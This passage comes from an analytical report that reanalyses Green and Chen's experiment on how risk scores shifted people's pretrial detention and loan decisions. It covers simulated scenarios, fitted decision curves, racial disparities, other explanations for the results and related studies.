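The regression can show whether the rule changed, but not how many more people were jailed or refused loans as a result. To estimate that number, Green and Chen compared four combinations of risk estimates and decision rules. The last column below applies these combinations to the invented applicant from the start of the section, and also assumes that officers who see scores would reject 60% of applicants whose risk they perceive as 40%.

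| Scenario | Estimate of risk | Decision rule | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | Without score (40%) | Without score | 40% |
| 2. Only the rule changes | Without score (40%) | With score | 60% |
| 3. Only the estimate changes | With score (20%) | Without score | 20% |
| 4. Both change | With score (20%) | With score | 40% |

Supporters of the tools expect Scenario 3. Green and Chen ruled out Scenario 2 because earlier research, including their 554-participant experiment in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), had shown that scores affect people's estimates.

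In the experiment, participants without scores were in Scenario 1, and those with scores were in Scenario 4. Comparing those two scenarios would suggest that the score made no difference to this applicant. The effect of the changed rule is the 20-point gap between Scenarios 3 and 4. But no group was in Scenario 3, because people who see a score can't be told to keep using the rule they would have followed without it.

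Green and Chen therefore simulated all four scenarios to compare them on the same terms. They used the 300 cases in each setting to fit one model of how people estimate risk from a profile and another of how often people make the harsh decision given the profile and the perceived risk. Each model had a version with scores and a version without. For Scenario 3, they put the risk estimate from the version with scores into the decision model without scores. The other three pairings gave the other scenarios. Green and Chen then applied all four pairings to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants whom no participant had judged. In each of 1,000 trials, they used the resulting probabilities to draw a decision for each person in each scenario.

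To check the models, the researchers left out one of the 300 cases at a time, fitted the models to the other 299 and predicted the missing one. The predicted rate of harsh decisions was off by an average of 5.9 percentage points for defendants and 7.3 for loan applicants. Predictions were too high about as often as too low, so the errors largely cancel out in totals for thousands of people, but a prediction for any one person could be quite inaccurate. The check covers only Scenarios 1 and 4 because the other two had no real decisions to compare with the simulated ones.

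The narrow spread of the 1,000 trials also understates the uncertainty in the simulated effects. It shows how much the totals would vary by chance if the fitted models were exactly right, but the models came from 300 cases per setting and could be wrong.

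## What the scores did to detention and loan decisions

### Estimates of risk became more accurate and lower

In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw risk scores predicted outcomes better in both settings. On the Brier scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants.

These gains started from a low base. Answering 50% every time earns 0.75, and participants without a score earned slightly less than that on defendants and no more on loans. Even with a score, they earned less than they would have by giving one sensible answer for everyone. Among the 300 defendants, 36.0% missed court or had a new arrest, so answering 40% for all of them would have earned 0.77. Among the 300 loan applicants, 15.3% defaulted, so answering 20% for all of them would have earned 0.87. Participants fell short partly because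 they disagreed a good deal about the same person, and wild guesses earn less.

The scores also lowered participants' estimates of risk. The average estimate for loan applicants fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, and 92.3% of applicants got a lower estimate. Participants without a score estimated the chance of default at more than twice the true rate, and those with a score still overestimated it by 9 percentage points. The estimates for defendants were closer to the truth even without a score. Their average fell only from 40.6% to 38.9%, and just 54.0% of defendants got a lower estimate.

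The scores also changed how much weight participants gave to details in the profiles. A previous missed court date added 28 points to a defendant's perceived risk without a score and 20 with one. Participants without a score rated a violent charge 3 points riskier than a drug charge, while those with a score rated it about 4 points less risky. Participants without a score paid no attention to age, but those with one took off nearly 2 points for every ten extra years. In the loan setting, participants with a score gave the interest rate more than twice as much weight and, unlike those without one, rated five-year loans as riskier than three-year loans. These changes brought participants closer to the tool's calculations, although the tool gave them only a percentage for each case.

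White defendants benefited more from the lower estimates than Black defendants did. Their average perceived risk fell from 38.4% to 35.7%, while the average for Black defendants fell from 41.7% to 40.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants had overestimated the risk of both groups, but they had overestimated white defendants' risk by more. The bad outcome occurred for 30.6% of white defendants and 39.2% of Black defendants. These outcomes are not a neutral measure of risk because they include arrests. Kelly Roberts Freeman of the National Center for State Courts says in Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* that a tool may predict a new arrest accurately and still only reflect how heavily police patrol the defendant's community.

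### Pretrial decisions became more sensitive to risk

If the scores had changed only these estimates, the curve linking perceived risk to detention would have stayed where it was. Instead it became steeper. With perceived risk R in units of ten points, the fitted log odds of detention were:

- without a score: −2.74 + 0.60 × R
- with a score: −3.88 + 0.87 × R

Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when participants saw no score and by 2.39 when they saw one. For example, if a defendant had a 20% chance of detention, a ten-point increase in perceived risk would raise it to 31% without a score and to 37% with one.

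At zero perceived risk, seeing scores cut the odds of detention to about a third of what they were without scores. The steeper slope offsets this as perceived risk rises, and the two effects cancel where 0.27 × R = 1.14, at a perceived risk of about 42%. Participants who saw scores were less likely to detain defendants below that level, and more likely to detain them above it, than participants who did not see scores.

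| Perceived risk | Chance of detention, no score | Chance of detention, score shown | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | −5.9 |
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | −7.2 |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | −6.3 |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | −1.8 |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | +4.7 |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | +8.7 |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | +8.8 |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | +6.9 |

The figures here are for a typical participant, meaning one of average strictness judging a defendant who is detained about as often as the perceived risk would suggest. That participant was equally likely to detain or release at a risk of about 46% without a score and 45% with one. By the threshold formula, the scores therefore barely changed how participants weighed a needless detention against a bad release at the middle of the curve. They did change how consistently participants released people below that point and detained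 people above it.

The fall at low perceived risk fits recommendation dependence and is the part that priming alone can't explain.

More defendants were on the lenient side of the crossing point than on the harsh side, so total detention fell. Participants without scores detained 44.5% of defendants on average, and those with scores detained 42.1%. Both the lower risk estimates and the new rule contributed. On the fitted curves, the average defendant has about a 42% chance of detention without a score. Lowering his perceived risk to 38.9% under the old rule would reduce that to 40%, and also applying the new rule reduces it to 38%.

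Detention decisions also matched defendants' later behavior more often. Green and Chen counted a decision as "accurate" if participants detained someone who had missed court or been arrested again, or released someone who had done neither. By that measure, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.4%. The share of decisions that detained someone who had come to court with no new arrest fell from 26.9% to 24.4%. (Green and Chen call this the false positive rate, but it is consistent with their other totals only if it is a share of all decisions.) They put quotation marks around "accuracy" because a detention decision has to weigh more than risk. Releasing everyone in the sample would have been 64% "accurate", which is higher than participants' accuracy with or without scores.

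### The racial gap in detention

Participants with scores detained fewer people in both racial groups, but the detention rate fell more for white defendants (from 38.7% to 35.9%) than for Black defendants (from 47.7% to 45.5%). Green and Chen report that the gap between the groups grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. The rates above imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, and Green and Chen don't explain the discrepancy.

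Either way, the observed increase is weak evidence on its own. The paper gives p-values for each group's reduction (0.014 for white defendants and 0.007 for Black defendants) but doesn't test whether the two reductions differ. Those p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between the reductions, so a widening of 0.6 points, or even 1.6, could easily be chance.

The steeper rule is much better established, and it is a reason to expect a wider gap between the two groups. Its extra slope of 0.27 is nine times its standard error. Among participants who saw scores, average perceived risk was 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. Switching from the old rule to the new one lowers a typical participant's chance of detaining the average white defendant by about 4 points, from 35% to 32% after rounding. For the average Black defendant, the chance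 falls by about 1 point, from 43% to 42%. The rule has no term for race, but the average Black defendant is closer to the 42% perceived risk at which both rules give the same chance of detention, and more Black defendants are above that point, where the new rule makes detention more likely.

News coverage tended to leave out part of this result. Government Technology reported the wider racial gap and quoted the changes at 30% and 60% perceived risk, but did not mention that participants with scores detained fewer people overall, including fewer Black defendants. The scores made decisions harsher for defendants whom participants saw as high-risk, and Black defendants were more likely to be in that group. But a reader of the article could think the scores had made pretrial decisions harsher overall.

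### Loan decisions became more risk-averse

In the loan setting the whole curve moved up:

- without a score: −4.15 + 0.60 × R
- with a score: −3.41 + 0.65 × R

Seeing scores made participants less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk. When an applicant seemed certain to repay, scores multiplied the odds of rejection by 2.09, raising a typical participant's chance of rejecting the applicant from 1.6% to 3.2%. That chance rose from 2.8% to 6.0% at a perceived risk of 10%, from 8.7% to 18.8% at 30%, and from 14.7% to 30.7% at 40%. The slope on perceived risk increased by only 0.05, which is no larger than the standard error, so there is no good evidence that participants became more sensitive to differences in risk between applicants.

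*Risk aversion* accurately describes the loan result but not the pretrial result, where participants became more lenient towards most defendants at the same perceived risk. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk on this research, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, covers both pretrial release and lending but describes the change in participants' decision-making simply as "increasing risk aversion".

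Without a score, a typical participant would have been equally likely to approve or reject an applicant at a perceived risk of about 69%. Under the threshold formula, that person treats turning away a good borrower as a little more than twice as bad as lending to someone who defaults. With a score, the point dropped to about 52%, where the two mistakes count about the same. These numbers are only illustrative, because they come from extending the fitted curves beyond nearly all the data. Participants with scores estimated the risk at 46% or below for 97.3% of applicants.

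These effects barely show in the overall rejection rates. Participants rejected 22.1% of applicants when they did not see scores and 23.1% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.159). But perceived risk had fallen by 14 points, so rejections should have fallen too.

For the average applicant, the score led participants to a better, lower estimate of risk, but they also applied a stricter rule, and the two changes cancelled out. Without a score, her perceived risk is 38.5%, so R = 3.85 and the log odds of rejection are −4.15 + 0.60 × 3.85 = −1.84, a chance of about 14%. With a score, her perceived risk is 24.3%, and the new rule gives −3.41 + 0.65 × 2.43 = −1.83, which is again about 14%. If participants had lowered their estimate but kept the old rule, the log odds would have been −4.15 + 0.60 × 2.43 = −2.69, a chance of about 6%, less than half as high.

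The average applicant's 14% chance of rejection is lower than the overall rejection rate of 22% or 23%. Most of the difference comes from the kind of model used, as Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) explain in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*. The fitted curve describes a participant of average strictness, but strict participants raise the average rejection rate more than lenient ones lower it. A participant one standard deviation stricter than average would reject this applicant 34% of the time, and one equally more lenient would do so 5% of the time. The average of those two rates is about 20%, well above 14%.

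Pavlou and colleagues tested an approximate correction that divides the log odds by a factor that grows with the variation between participants and cases. For the loan model, that factor is about 1.34. The table shows the corrected results for the average applicant beside the simulation's rejection rates for 4,231 other applicants with a range of perceived risks.

| What the score changes | Perceived risk | Rejected by a typical participant | Averaged over participants and cases | Rejected in the simulation |
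|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no score) | 38.5% | 14% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Only the estimate | 24.3% | 6% | 12% | 14.9% |
| The estimate and the rule | 24.3% | 14% | 20% | 23.2% |

The correction also qualifies the paper's statement that participants with scores were more than twice as likely to reject an applicant at nearly every level of perceived risk that came up. This is true of a typical participant, but averaged over everyone, the chance of rejection at a perceived risk of 30% rises from about 15% to about 25%, a large increase but less than double.

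### Changes for individual defendants and applicants

Green and Chen also examined this question without a fitted decision curve. For each of the 300 people in each setting, they compared the score's effect on perceived risk with its effect on the rate of harsh decisions. Among people whose perceived risk went down, the rejection rate fell for only 52.0% of loan applicants, and the detention rate fell for 59.3% of defendants.

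They then fitted a straight line through these changes. Each one-point change in perceived risk was associated with a 0.42-point change in rejections in the loan setting and a 0.23-point change in detentions in the pretrial setting. They take slopes this far below 1 as a sign that decisions did not follow risk estimates as they should have.

For loans, an unchanged rule would also have produced a slope well below 1, because the curve is fairly flat at low levels of risk. In the table above, a fall of 14 points in perceived risk under the old rule reduces rejections by only about 8 points, a slope of roughly 0.6. The height of the line is more informative. An applicant whose perceived risk fell by 10 points was, on average, 2.8 points *more* likely to be rejected. For an applicant whose perceived risk did not change, the line gives an increase of about 7 points. A change in perceived risk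 can't explain that increase, so the most likely explanation is a stricter rule.

For a defendant whose perceived risk did not change, the same calculation gives a *decrease* in detention of about 2 points, which is consistent with a rule that became more lenient for most people. The pretrial slope of 0.23 is harder to interpret because the perceived-risk estimates are noisy. Each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the change between two averages has a standard error of about 7. Most defendants' true change was probably smaller than that, and this much noise flattens the line however participants made their decisions.

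### What the figures 1.9 and 8.3 measure

According to the paper's abstract, the shift in how participants weighed risk "increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9%" and "reduced government aid by 8.3%". Both figures are percentage-point differences from the simulations. They compare the full effect of the scores with a hypothetical case in which the scores changed only people's estimates of risk.

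In the simulated loan decisions, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the change in the decision rule raised them by 8.3 points, to 23.2%. Of the 4,231 applicants in the simulation, about 940 would be rejected with no tool, 630 if the tool had only improved people's estimates, and 980 with the tool as participants used it, which is over 50% more than with improved estimates alone.

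Compared with no tool, though, the simulated rejection rate rose by only 1.0 point, close to the difference in participants' own decisions. On these figures, an agency that adopted the tool would lend to about as many people as before. "Reduced government aid by 8.3%" is therefore easy to misread as the effect of adopting the tool. The 8.3 points measure how much of the promised improvement the agency would miss.

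For an official deciding whether to buy the tool, the relevant comparison is with having no tool, and participants' loan decisions were slightly worse with it. The "accuracy" of their actual decisions fell from 72.2% to 70.5%, and the share of decisions that denied a loan to someone who had repaid rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. Both changes were statistically significant. Testing the claim that scores merely inform people requires the other comparison.

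In the simulation, most of the additional people rejected under the stricter rule had in fact repaid their loans. They accounted for 6.6 of the 8.3 extra points of rejections, or about 80%. About 83% of all the borrowers in the data repaid, so the extra rejections identified future defaulters hardly better than rejecting applicants at random would have.

For pretrial decisions, the choice of comparison makes little difference because better estimates alone barely changed detention rates for either racial group or "accuracy" in the simulation. The new rule then lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. This is the 1.9-point increase reported in the abstract, or about a third in relative terms. The new rule also raised "accuracy" from 57.7% to 60.4%, and the share of decisions that detained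 someone who had come to court with no new arrest fell from 27.4% to 24.2%.

This doesn't fully match Green and Chen's summary of both settings, which is that the shifts in decision-making counteracted the potential benefits of better predictions. The summary fits the loan results. In the pretrial simulation, however, better predictions brought no benefit by themselves, and the shift in the rule produced all of the fall in detention and all of the growth in the racial gap. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might accept that trade, while someone who thinks courts must not widen racial disparities might not. Green and Chen's deeper objection, that nobody would have debated or approved the change, applies in either case.

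The 1.9-point figure is also less certain than its reported significance level (P < 0.001) suggests, because that level reflects only chance variation between runs of the simulation. If the models' errors for individual defendants differ between the two groups, they might not cancel out in the racial gap. The loan effect is more than four times as large and is better supported by participants' actual decisions.

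### Why the two settings might differ

Green and Chen say they don't know why the scores had different effects in the two settings. They guess that it depends on how people already think about risk in each one. Most people may assume that a pretrial decision is largely about risk, in which case a score reinforces that focus. They may not think of a government home-repair loan that way, so a score makes them worry about default, which they would otherwise have given little thought.

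The fitted rules without scores support this guess only in part. Ten extra points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of a harsh decision by 1.82 in both settings, whereas the pretrial curve should have been steeper if participants had already been more inclined to decide by risk in pretrial cases. But participants did tolerate much less risk from defendants than from loan applicants. At a perceived risk of 30%, a typical participant without a score had a 28% chance of detaining the defendant and only a 9% chance of rejecting the applicant.

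With scores, most of that difference disappears at the lower levels of risk, where nearly all the loan applicants were.

| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Rejection, no score | Detention, score shown | Rejection, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 17.7% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 21.8% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 14.7% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

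At a perceived risk of 20%, participants without scores were more than three times as likely to detain a defendant as to reject a loan applicant. Participants with scores were about equally likely to do either, at around 11%, because their pretrial decisions were more lenient and their loan decisions stricter. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, but people may react to a percentage in much the same way whatever it measures, so that a 20% risk seems fairly low and a 60% risk seems high in both settings. If so, participants with scores would be giving less weight to what being jailed or refused a loan means for the person concerned.

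That is speculation based on two curves, which separate again above 30%. Comparing two settings can't establish whether it or the guess about people's existing ideas of risk is right, because the settings differed in other ways. Pretrial profiles gave the defendant's race and gender, while loan profiles gave neither. The scores had also lowered perceived risk by 14 points for loan applicants but by less than 2 for defendants, so the loan result depends far more on whether decision-makers had lowered their own estimates as much as the people making predictions did.

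## Other explanations of the experimental result

The fitted curves show that, at the same average perceived risk, participants who saw risk scores made different decisions from those who did not. A change in the weight participants gave to risk would produce this difference, but so could other changes, partly because the perceived risk attached to each decision came from other people's estimates.

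### Four explanations that Green and Chen reject

A score might make people more confident in their estimates without making them care more about risk. Someone unsure whether a defendant's risk is 20% or 50% may fall back on a general leaning toward release or detention, but would act on a 20% score they trusted. Scores would then reduce detention of low-risk defendants and increase detention of high-risk ones, as they did in the experiment. Green and Chen answer that in the loan setting, scores made participants twice as likely to reject even applicants who seemed certain to repay, which greater confidence in repayment can't explain. They also asked participants at the end to rate their confidence from 1 to 7, and seeing scores did not significantly change the ratings in either setting.

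This reply works for loans. Extending it to pretrial decisions assumes that the same cause operated in both settings, but the results differed and Green and Chen don't know why. The confidence ratings are more direct evidence, but a single rating after 30 decisions is a crude measure. Green and Chen add that greater confidence would have the same effect as greater concern about risk, because either would make perceived risk matter more to the decision. The effect on who goes to jail would be the same, but a judge who relies more on an estimate because it has become more reliable may still care about liberty as much as before.

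A second possibility is that the scores lowered predictors' risk estimates more than decision-makers'. Green and Chen reply that almost half of the loan applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often when participants saw scores. They argue that the scores would have had to lower predictors' estimates for these applicants while raising decision-makers' estimates, which is implausible.

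Chance could produce the same pattern. If decision-makers had ignored the scores, each applicant's rejection rate would still have differed between the two groups, going up for about half of the applicants and down for the rest. Each applicant received only about 41 decisions per group, so chance alone could move the rate by around 9 points.

A better argument that decision-makers didn't ignore the scores completely is that applicants whose perceived risk fell further also tended to receive more favorable decisions. Different people made the predictions and the decisions, so shared errors can't explain that link. Decision-makers must have used the scores to some extent, but they may have discounted them. Predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same percentage scale as the tool, while decision-makers had neither reason to stay close to the score. Suppose decision-makers'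 estimates for the average applicant fell only half as far as predictors' did, to about 31%. Under the old rule, a typical participant would then reject her 9% of the time, instead of the 6% implied by the full fall. The observed figure was 14%, so this discount would explain only part of the gap.

Green and Chen also consider whether the scores only added noise to decisions. They point out that detention fell by a statistically significant amount and that changes in decisions loosely followed changes in perceived risk. The shapes of the curves also count against noise. Random decisions would flatten the pretrial curve, but it became steeper. In the loan setting, random decisions could raise low rejection rates, but about 7% of decisions would have to be random at a perceived risk of 10%, and 45% at a perceived risk of 40%. There is no obvious reason for people to decide at random so much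 more often when risk is higher.

The last of the four explanations is that scores made participants see less benefit in a loan, rather than worry more about default. Green and Chen see little reason for a risk score to reduce the perceived benefits by enough to offset such a large fall in perceived risk. They add that the practical effect would be similar. The first reply is only a judgement of plausibility, and the decisions can't test it, because giving more weight to defaults moves the threshold in the same way as giving less weight to the benefits of loans. The change also might not involve values, since a participant who sees a low score might conclude that the applicant could borrow from a bank and so needs the government's money less.

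### Less disagreement about each defendant

Green and Chen do not discuss two further explanations, and no published critique appears to discuss them either. The calculations below are original to this report and use only figures from the paper. Nobody has checked them against the raw data.

Showing participants a risk score could make the curve steeper without changing anyone's threshold for detention. Suppose every participant detains anyone whose risk she puts above 42%. If the estimates for one defendant average 30%, some participants will think 10% and others 55%, and those who think 55% will detain him. If they all see a score of 30%, fewer will guess as high as 55%, so fewer will detain him. If the estimates for another defendant average 60%, showing a score of 60% will lead fewer participants to guess below 42%, so more will detain him.

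The table compares this model with the fitted results. The model assumes that individual estimates are normally distributed around the average, with a standard deviation that falls from 30 points to 20 when participants see scores.

| Average perceived risk | Model, spread of 30 points | Model, spread of 20 points | Fitted, no score | Fitted, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% detained | 27% | 28% | 22% |
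| 60% | 73% detained | 82% | 70% | 79% |

The model produces changes of −7 and +9 points, almost the same as the fitted changes. Whether this explanation is right depends on how much the spread really fell. The published figure of about 22 points combines participants who saw scores with those who didn't.

The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the spread in each group. Green and Chen score predictions so that 1 is perfect, and subtracting the average score from 1 gives the average squared error. For each defendant, this error is the squared error of the average estimate plus the variance of individual estimates around that average. In the pretrial setting, the average squared error fell from 0.28 to 0.25. If the average estimates were about equally accurate in both groups, the whole drop of 0.03 came from lower variance. Given the overall spread of 22 points, the spread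 would then be about 25 points without risk scores and 19 with them. The spread would have fallen less if the average estimates also became more accurate, and rounding in the accuracy figures could shift both spreads by a few points. A similar calculation for loans, which allows for the large improvement in the average estimate, gives spreads of about 26 and 19 points.

If the spread in perceived risk narrows from 25 to 19 points and everyone has a threshold of 42%, detention would fall by 5 points at a perceived risk of 30% and rise by 6 points at 60%. People's thresholds differ, though, and seeing a score need not make them more alike. If thresholds had a standard deviation of 20 points, the changes would shrink to a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 3. Less disagreement about risk could account for roughly a third to three-quarters of the steepening, or less if thresholds vary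 even more.

The smaller spread in perceived risk can't explain the loan result. Nearly all loan applicants were well below the 69% threshold of a typical participant without a score. At an average perceived risk of 30%, reducing the spread from 26 points to 19 with that threshold would cut rejections from 7% to 2%, because fewer participants would mistakenly think the applicant was very risky. Rejections at that level rose from 9% to 19% instead, so accounting for the smaller spread makes the shift in loan decisions look larger.

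### When the same person estimates and answers

The spread across people doesn't matter if researchers compare each person's answer with that person's own estimate. Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton did this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, the closest outside test of Green and Chen's finding. Their 531 participants, also recruited on Mechanical Turk, read about 40 people convicted in Pennsylvania. For each one, they estimated the percentage chance of rearrest within three years and then predicted, yes or no, whether the person had been rearrested. They judged the first 14 without a tool's score. For the next 25, half of the participants saw the score immediately, and half answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

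The relationship between people's percentages and their yes-or-no answers was very similar with and without the score. The scatter explanation predicts this, since the curve should stop getting steeper once each answer is paired with that person's own estimate. But Green and Chen could expect the same result, because participants were predicting rearrest and so had no defendant's liberty to weigh against risk. Asking everyone for a percentage first may also have made both groups think about risk. The study therefore doesn't settle the question, but it shows that researchers can collect the data needed to do so.

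The study by Fogliato and colleagues also shows that yes-or-no predictions are a poor measure of what people value. Participants received bonuses for accuracy, so they earned most by predicting rearrest whenever they put the risk above 50%. Only about a third always did so. When participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted rearrest 26% of the time, and most used no fixed threshold. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty with numbers, carelessness and a feeling that one kind of mistake was worse. If people depart this far from a threshold they are paid to follow, we can't treat a curve fitted to unpaid decisions as a direct measure of how they weigh two harms.

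### Rejecting the riskiest applicants in the group

The loan result may instead have arisen because participants rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants with or without scores, whatever the percentages were. They rejected an average of 6.6 of their 30 applicants when they saw no scores and 6.9 when they did.

Suppose participants reject the fifth of applicants they see as riskiest, and the cutoff for that fifth is a perceived default risk of 44% without scores and 30% with them. Participants would then approve an applicant they put at 35% if they had no scores, but reject that applicant if they did. This would appear as risk aversion in Green and Chen's regression, because rejections rise at the same perceived risk. But participants need not have decided that avoiding default matters more than repairing a leaking roof, and may not have compared the two at all.

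Ranking could also have contributed a little to the steeper pretrial curve. Scores narrowed some differences in perceived risk between defendants. For example, a missed court date added less to perceived risk when people saw a score. People who ranked defendants would then seem to react more strongly to each remaining point of difference in perceived risk.

If people judge applicants against each other, they have to learn the usual range as they go, so their standards should drift. In the loan regression, participants' harshness did vary with their position in the sequence of 30 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.29 in log odds, compared with only 0.07 for pretrial decisions. Participants had also expected far more defaults than the loan tool predicted, which would give those who saw scores more to learn. But Green and Chen do not report whether participants became stricter or more lenient,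 or whether the drift was larger among those who saw scores.

Other studies have also found that reassuring risk scores have little effect on yes-or-no answers. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants who had predicted no rearrest changed their answer about half the time after seeing a score that pointed to rearrest. Those who had predicted rearrest changed their answer only 15% of the time after seeing a score that pointed to no rearrest. In Green and Chen's loan setting, most scores were reassuring.

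Part of this reluctance may come from defending a first answer, which Green and Chen's participants never gave. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, including Fogliato's, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake news. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. But defending a first answer can't be the whole explanation. In Fogliato's study, participants who saw the score from the start disagreed with the tool's implied yes-or-no answer in 34.6% of cases, the same rate as those who had answered first.

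The reason for a rejection makes little difference to the applicant. If officials reject a fixed share of applicants, better estimates still don't lead to more loans, and most of the benefit that Green and Chen calculated is lost. But the remedy would depend on the reason. An official who has become too afraid of default might need a reminder of the programme's purpose, while one who always rejects the bottom fifth might need to see how safe the whole group is.

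### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could do some of this work with only the data from the 2021 experiment. They could replace the rough calculation above by publishing the actual spread of risk estimates separately for participants with and without scores. They could then simulate how much steeper the pretrial curve should become if thresholds stayed the same. Any steepening beyond that would need another explanation.

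The same data could test the ranking explanation, because participants judged random sets of 30 applicants and some sets were riskier than others. If people reject the worst fifth of their set, the same applicant should be rejected less often in a riskier set, whereas with a fixed threshold the other applicants should make no difference. A new experiment could provide a stronger test by giving one group a much safer pool. Participants with fixed thresholds would reject fewer people from it, while those using a quota would reject about as many.

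Decision-makers' own risk estimates are harder to measure, because asking for them before a decision may change the decision. Researchers could avoid this by asking after the last of the 30 decisions. Some participants might then adjust their estimates to justify their decisions, but comparing those estimates with the predictors' would still show whether decision-makers had largely discounted the scores.

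Even if a threshold did move, the cause might not be a change in what the person values. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, for instance, the threshold moves because the person now has more to lose by going against the advice.

### Decisions without a stated payoff

Green and Chen told participants which considerations mattered but not how much weight to give each, and they paid decision-makers $3 whatever they chose. Under these instructions, someone who thought jailing a person needlessly was nine times as bad as releasing someone who would miss court could reasonably release a defendant with an 85% risk of missing court.

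*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can't call a decision bad unless participants had enough information to work out a good one. Participants need to know the available actions, the possible outcomes, and how each combination of the two is scored. They also need enough information to judge how likely each outcome is. The researcher should then compare a participant's choice with the best choice available on that information, not with what happened later. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

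The three researchers examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that researchers could define, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best response. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* was among the 10, but the review did not cover their 2021 study.

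The "accuracy" and "false positive" figures for the 2021 decisions don't show that participants decided badly, with or without scores. The figures count an approval as wrong if the borrower later defaulted, even when her risk of default was only 10%. They also count a bad loan and a needless refusal as equally serious, although nobody told participants to weigh them equally.

The main finding doesn't depend on those figures. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that AI assistance changed decisions, even when the task has no defined best answer. Green and Chen assigned participants at random and compared how the two groups decided, so they can conclude that the scores changed decisions without judging which group decided better.

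The missing payoff makes the cause of the change less clear. Hullman and colleagues warn that people who don't know how researchers will judge their choices will make different guesses about the goal. For example, a participant who sees a default risk score beside every application might guess that the researchers want her to use it, and reject more applicants even though her own view of the loan programme hasn't changed. The same could happen in a real agency if officials thought a new tool meant their managers wanted fewer defaults. Policy would still change without debate, but through officials' beliefs about their instructions rather than through their values.

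Researchers could remove the ambiguity by paying set amounts for each type of correct prediction. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) describes an experiment that paid one group $0.36 for correctly predicting a rearrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none, and reversed the amounts for another group. If wrong answers earn nothing, the first group should predict rearrest whenever the risk is above one-third, and the second whenever it is above two-thirds. If seeing a risk score made people depart from those thresholds, the score would be causing errors.

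But an experiment with a stated payoff would test whether people can follow a balance that someone else has chosen. Green and Chen wanted to know how people strike the balance themselves, as judges must. A study could include both tasks. If scores changed decisions only when participants had no stated payoff, that would suggest that the scores change people's goals or their guesses about the goal. If scores changed decisions by the same amount in both tasks, the more likely cause would be a general habit in how people use numbers.

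### Replications and reanalyses

No outside team appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the 2021 experiment. The closest is Green and Chen's own repeat of their small trial on pretrial release, which gave consistent results five months apart. The loan effect is the larger of the two and the one that less disagreement can't explain, but it comes from a single run with 1,100 people, and they have not reported repeating it.

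In two earlier studies, from 2019, Green and Chen found that scores raised participants' estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues did not reproduce this result. They found about the same influence for both groups, perhaps because their tool used race as an input and their cases came from sentencing rather than pretrial release. The failed replication concerns how scores affect estimates of risk, so it isn't evidence against a shift in the decision rule, but it shows that results from this kind of online experiment can depend on the tool and the cases.

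## What participants noticed about their own decisions

In the exit survey for Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, participants who had seen risk scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, in both the pretrial and loan settings. Yet their detention decisions had depended more on perceived risk than the other group's, and they had rejected more loan applicants at the same perceived risk.

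Participants who had seen scores expressed slightly less support than those who had not, by 0.21 standard deviations for pretrial decisions (P = 0.003) and 0.23 for loans (P = 0.001). If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had seen scores would express less support about 56% of the time.

The survey also had participants divide 100 points among four goals, according to how much a judge or government loan officer should value each.

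| Goal | Average points, no score | Average points, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial: incapacitation | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Pretrial: freedom | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| Pretrial: rehabilitation | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Pretrial: deterrence | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Loans: likelihood to pay | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Loans: equity | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| Loans: economic development | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| Loans: neighbourhood stability | 17.9 | 18.8 |

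None of these differences was statistically significant. The survey was large enough to detect a substantial rise, though. The published P-values imply that the scores could plausibly have added no more than about one point to incapacitation or to likelihood to pay. In the loan decisions, the weight that a typical participant gave to a default, relative to a needless refusal, had roughly doubled. If the stated priorities had changed in the same proportion, likelihood to pay would have gone from 41 points to nearly 60. (This is only a loose comparison, because there is no fixed way to convert points into a threshold.)

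The two groups' confidence ratings hardly differed either, by 0.08 standard deviations for pretrial decisions and 0.09 for loans.

### What the survey can and cannot show

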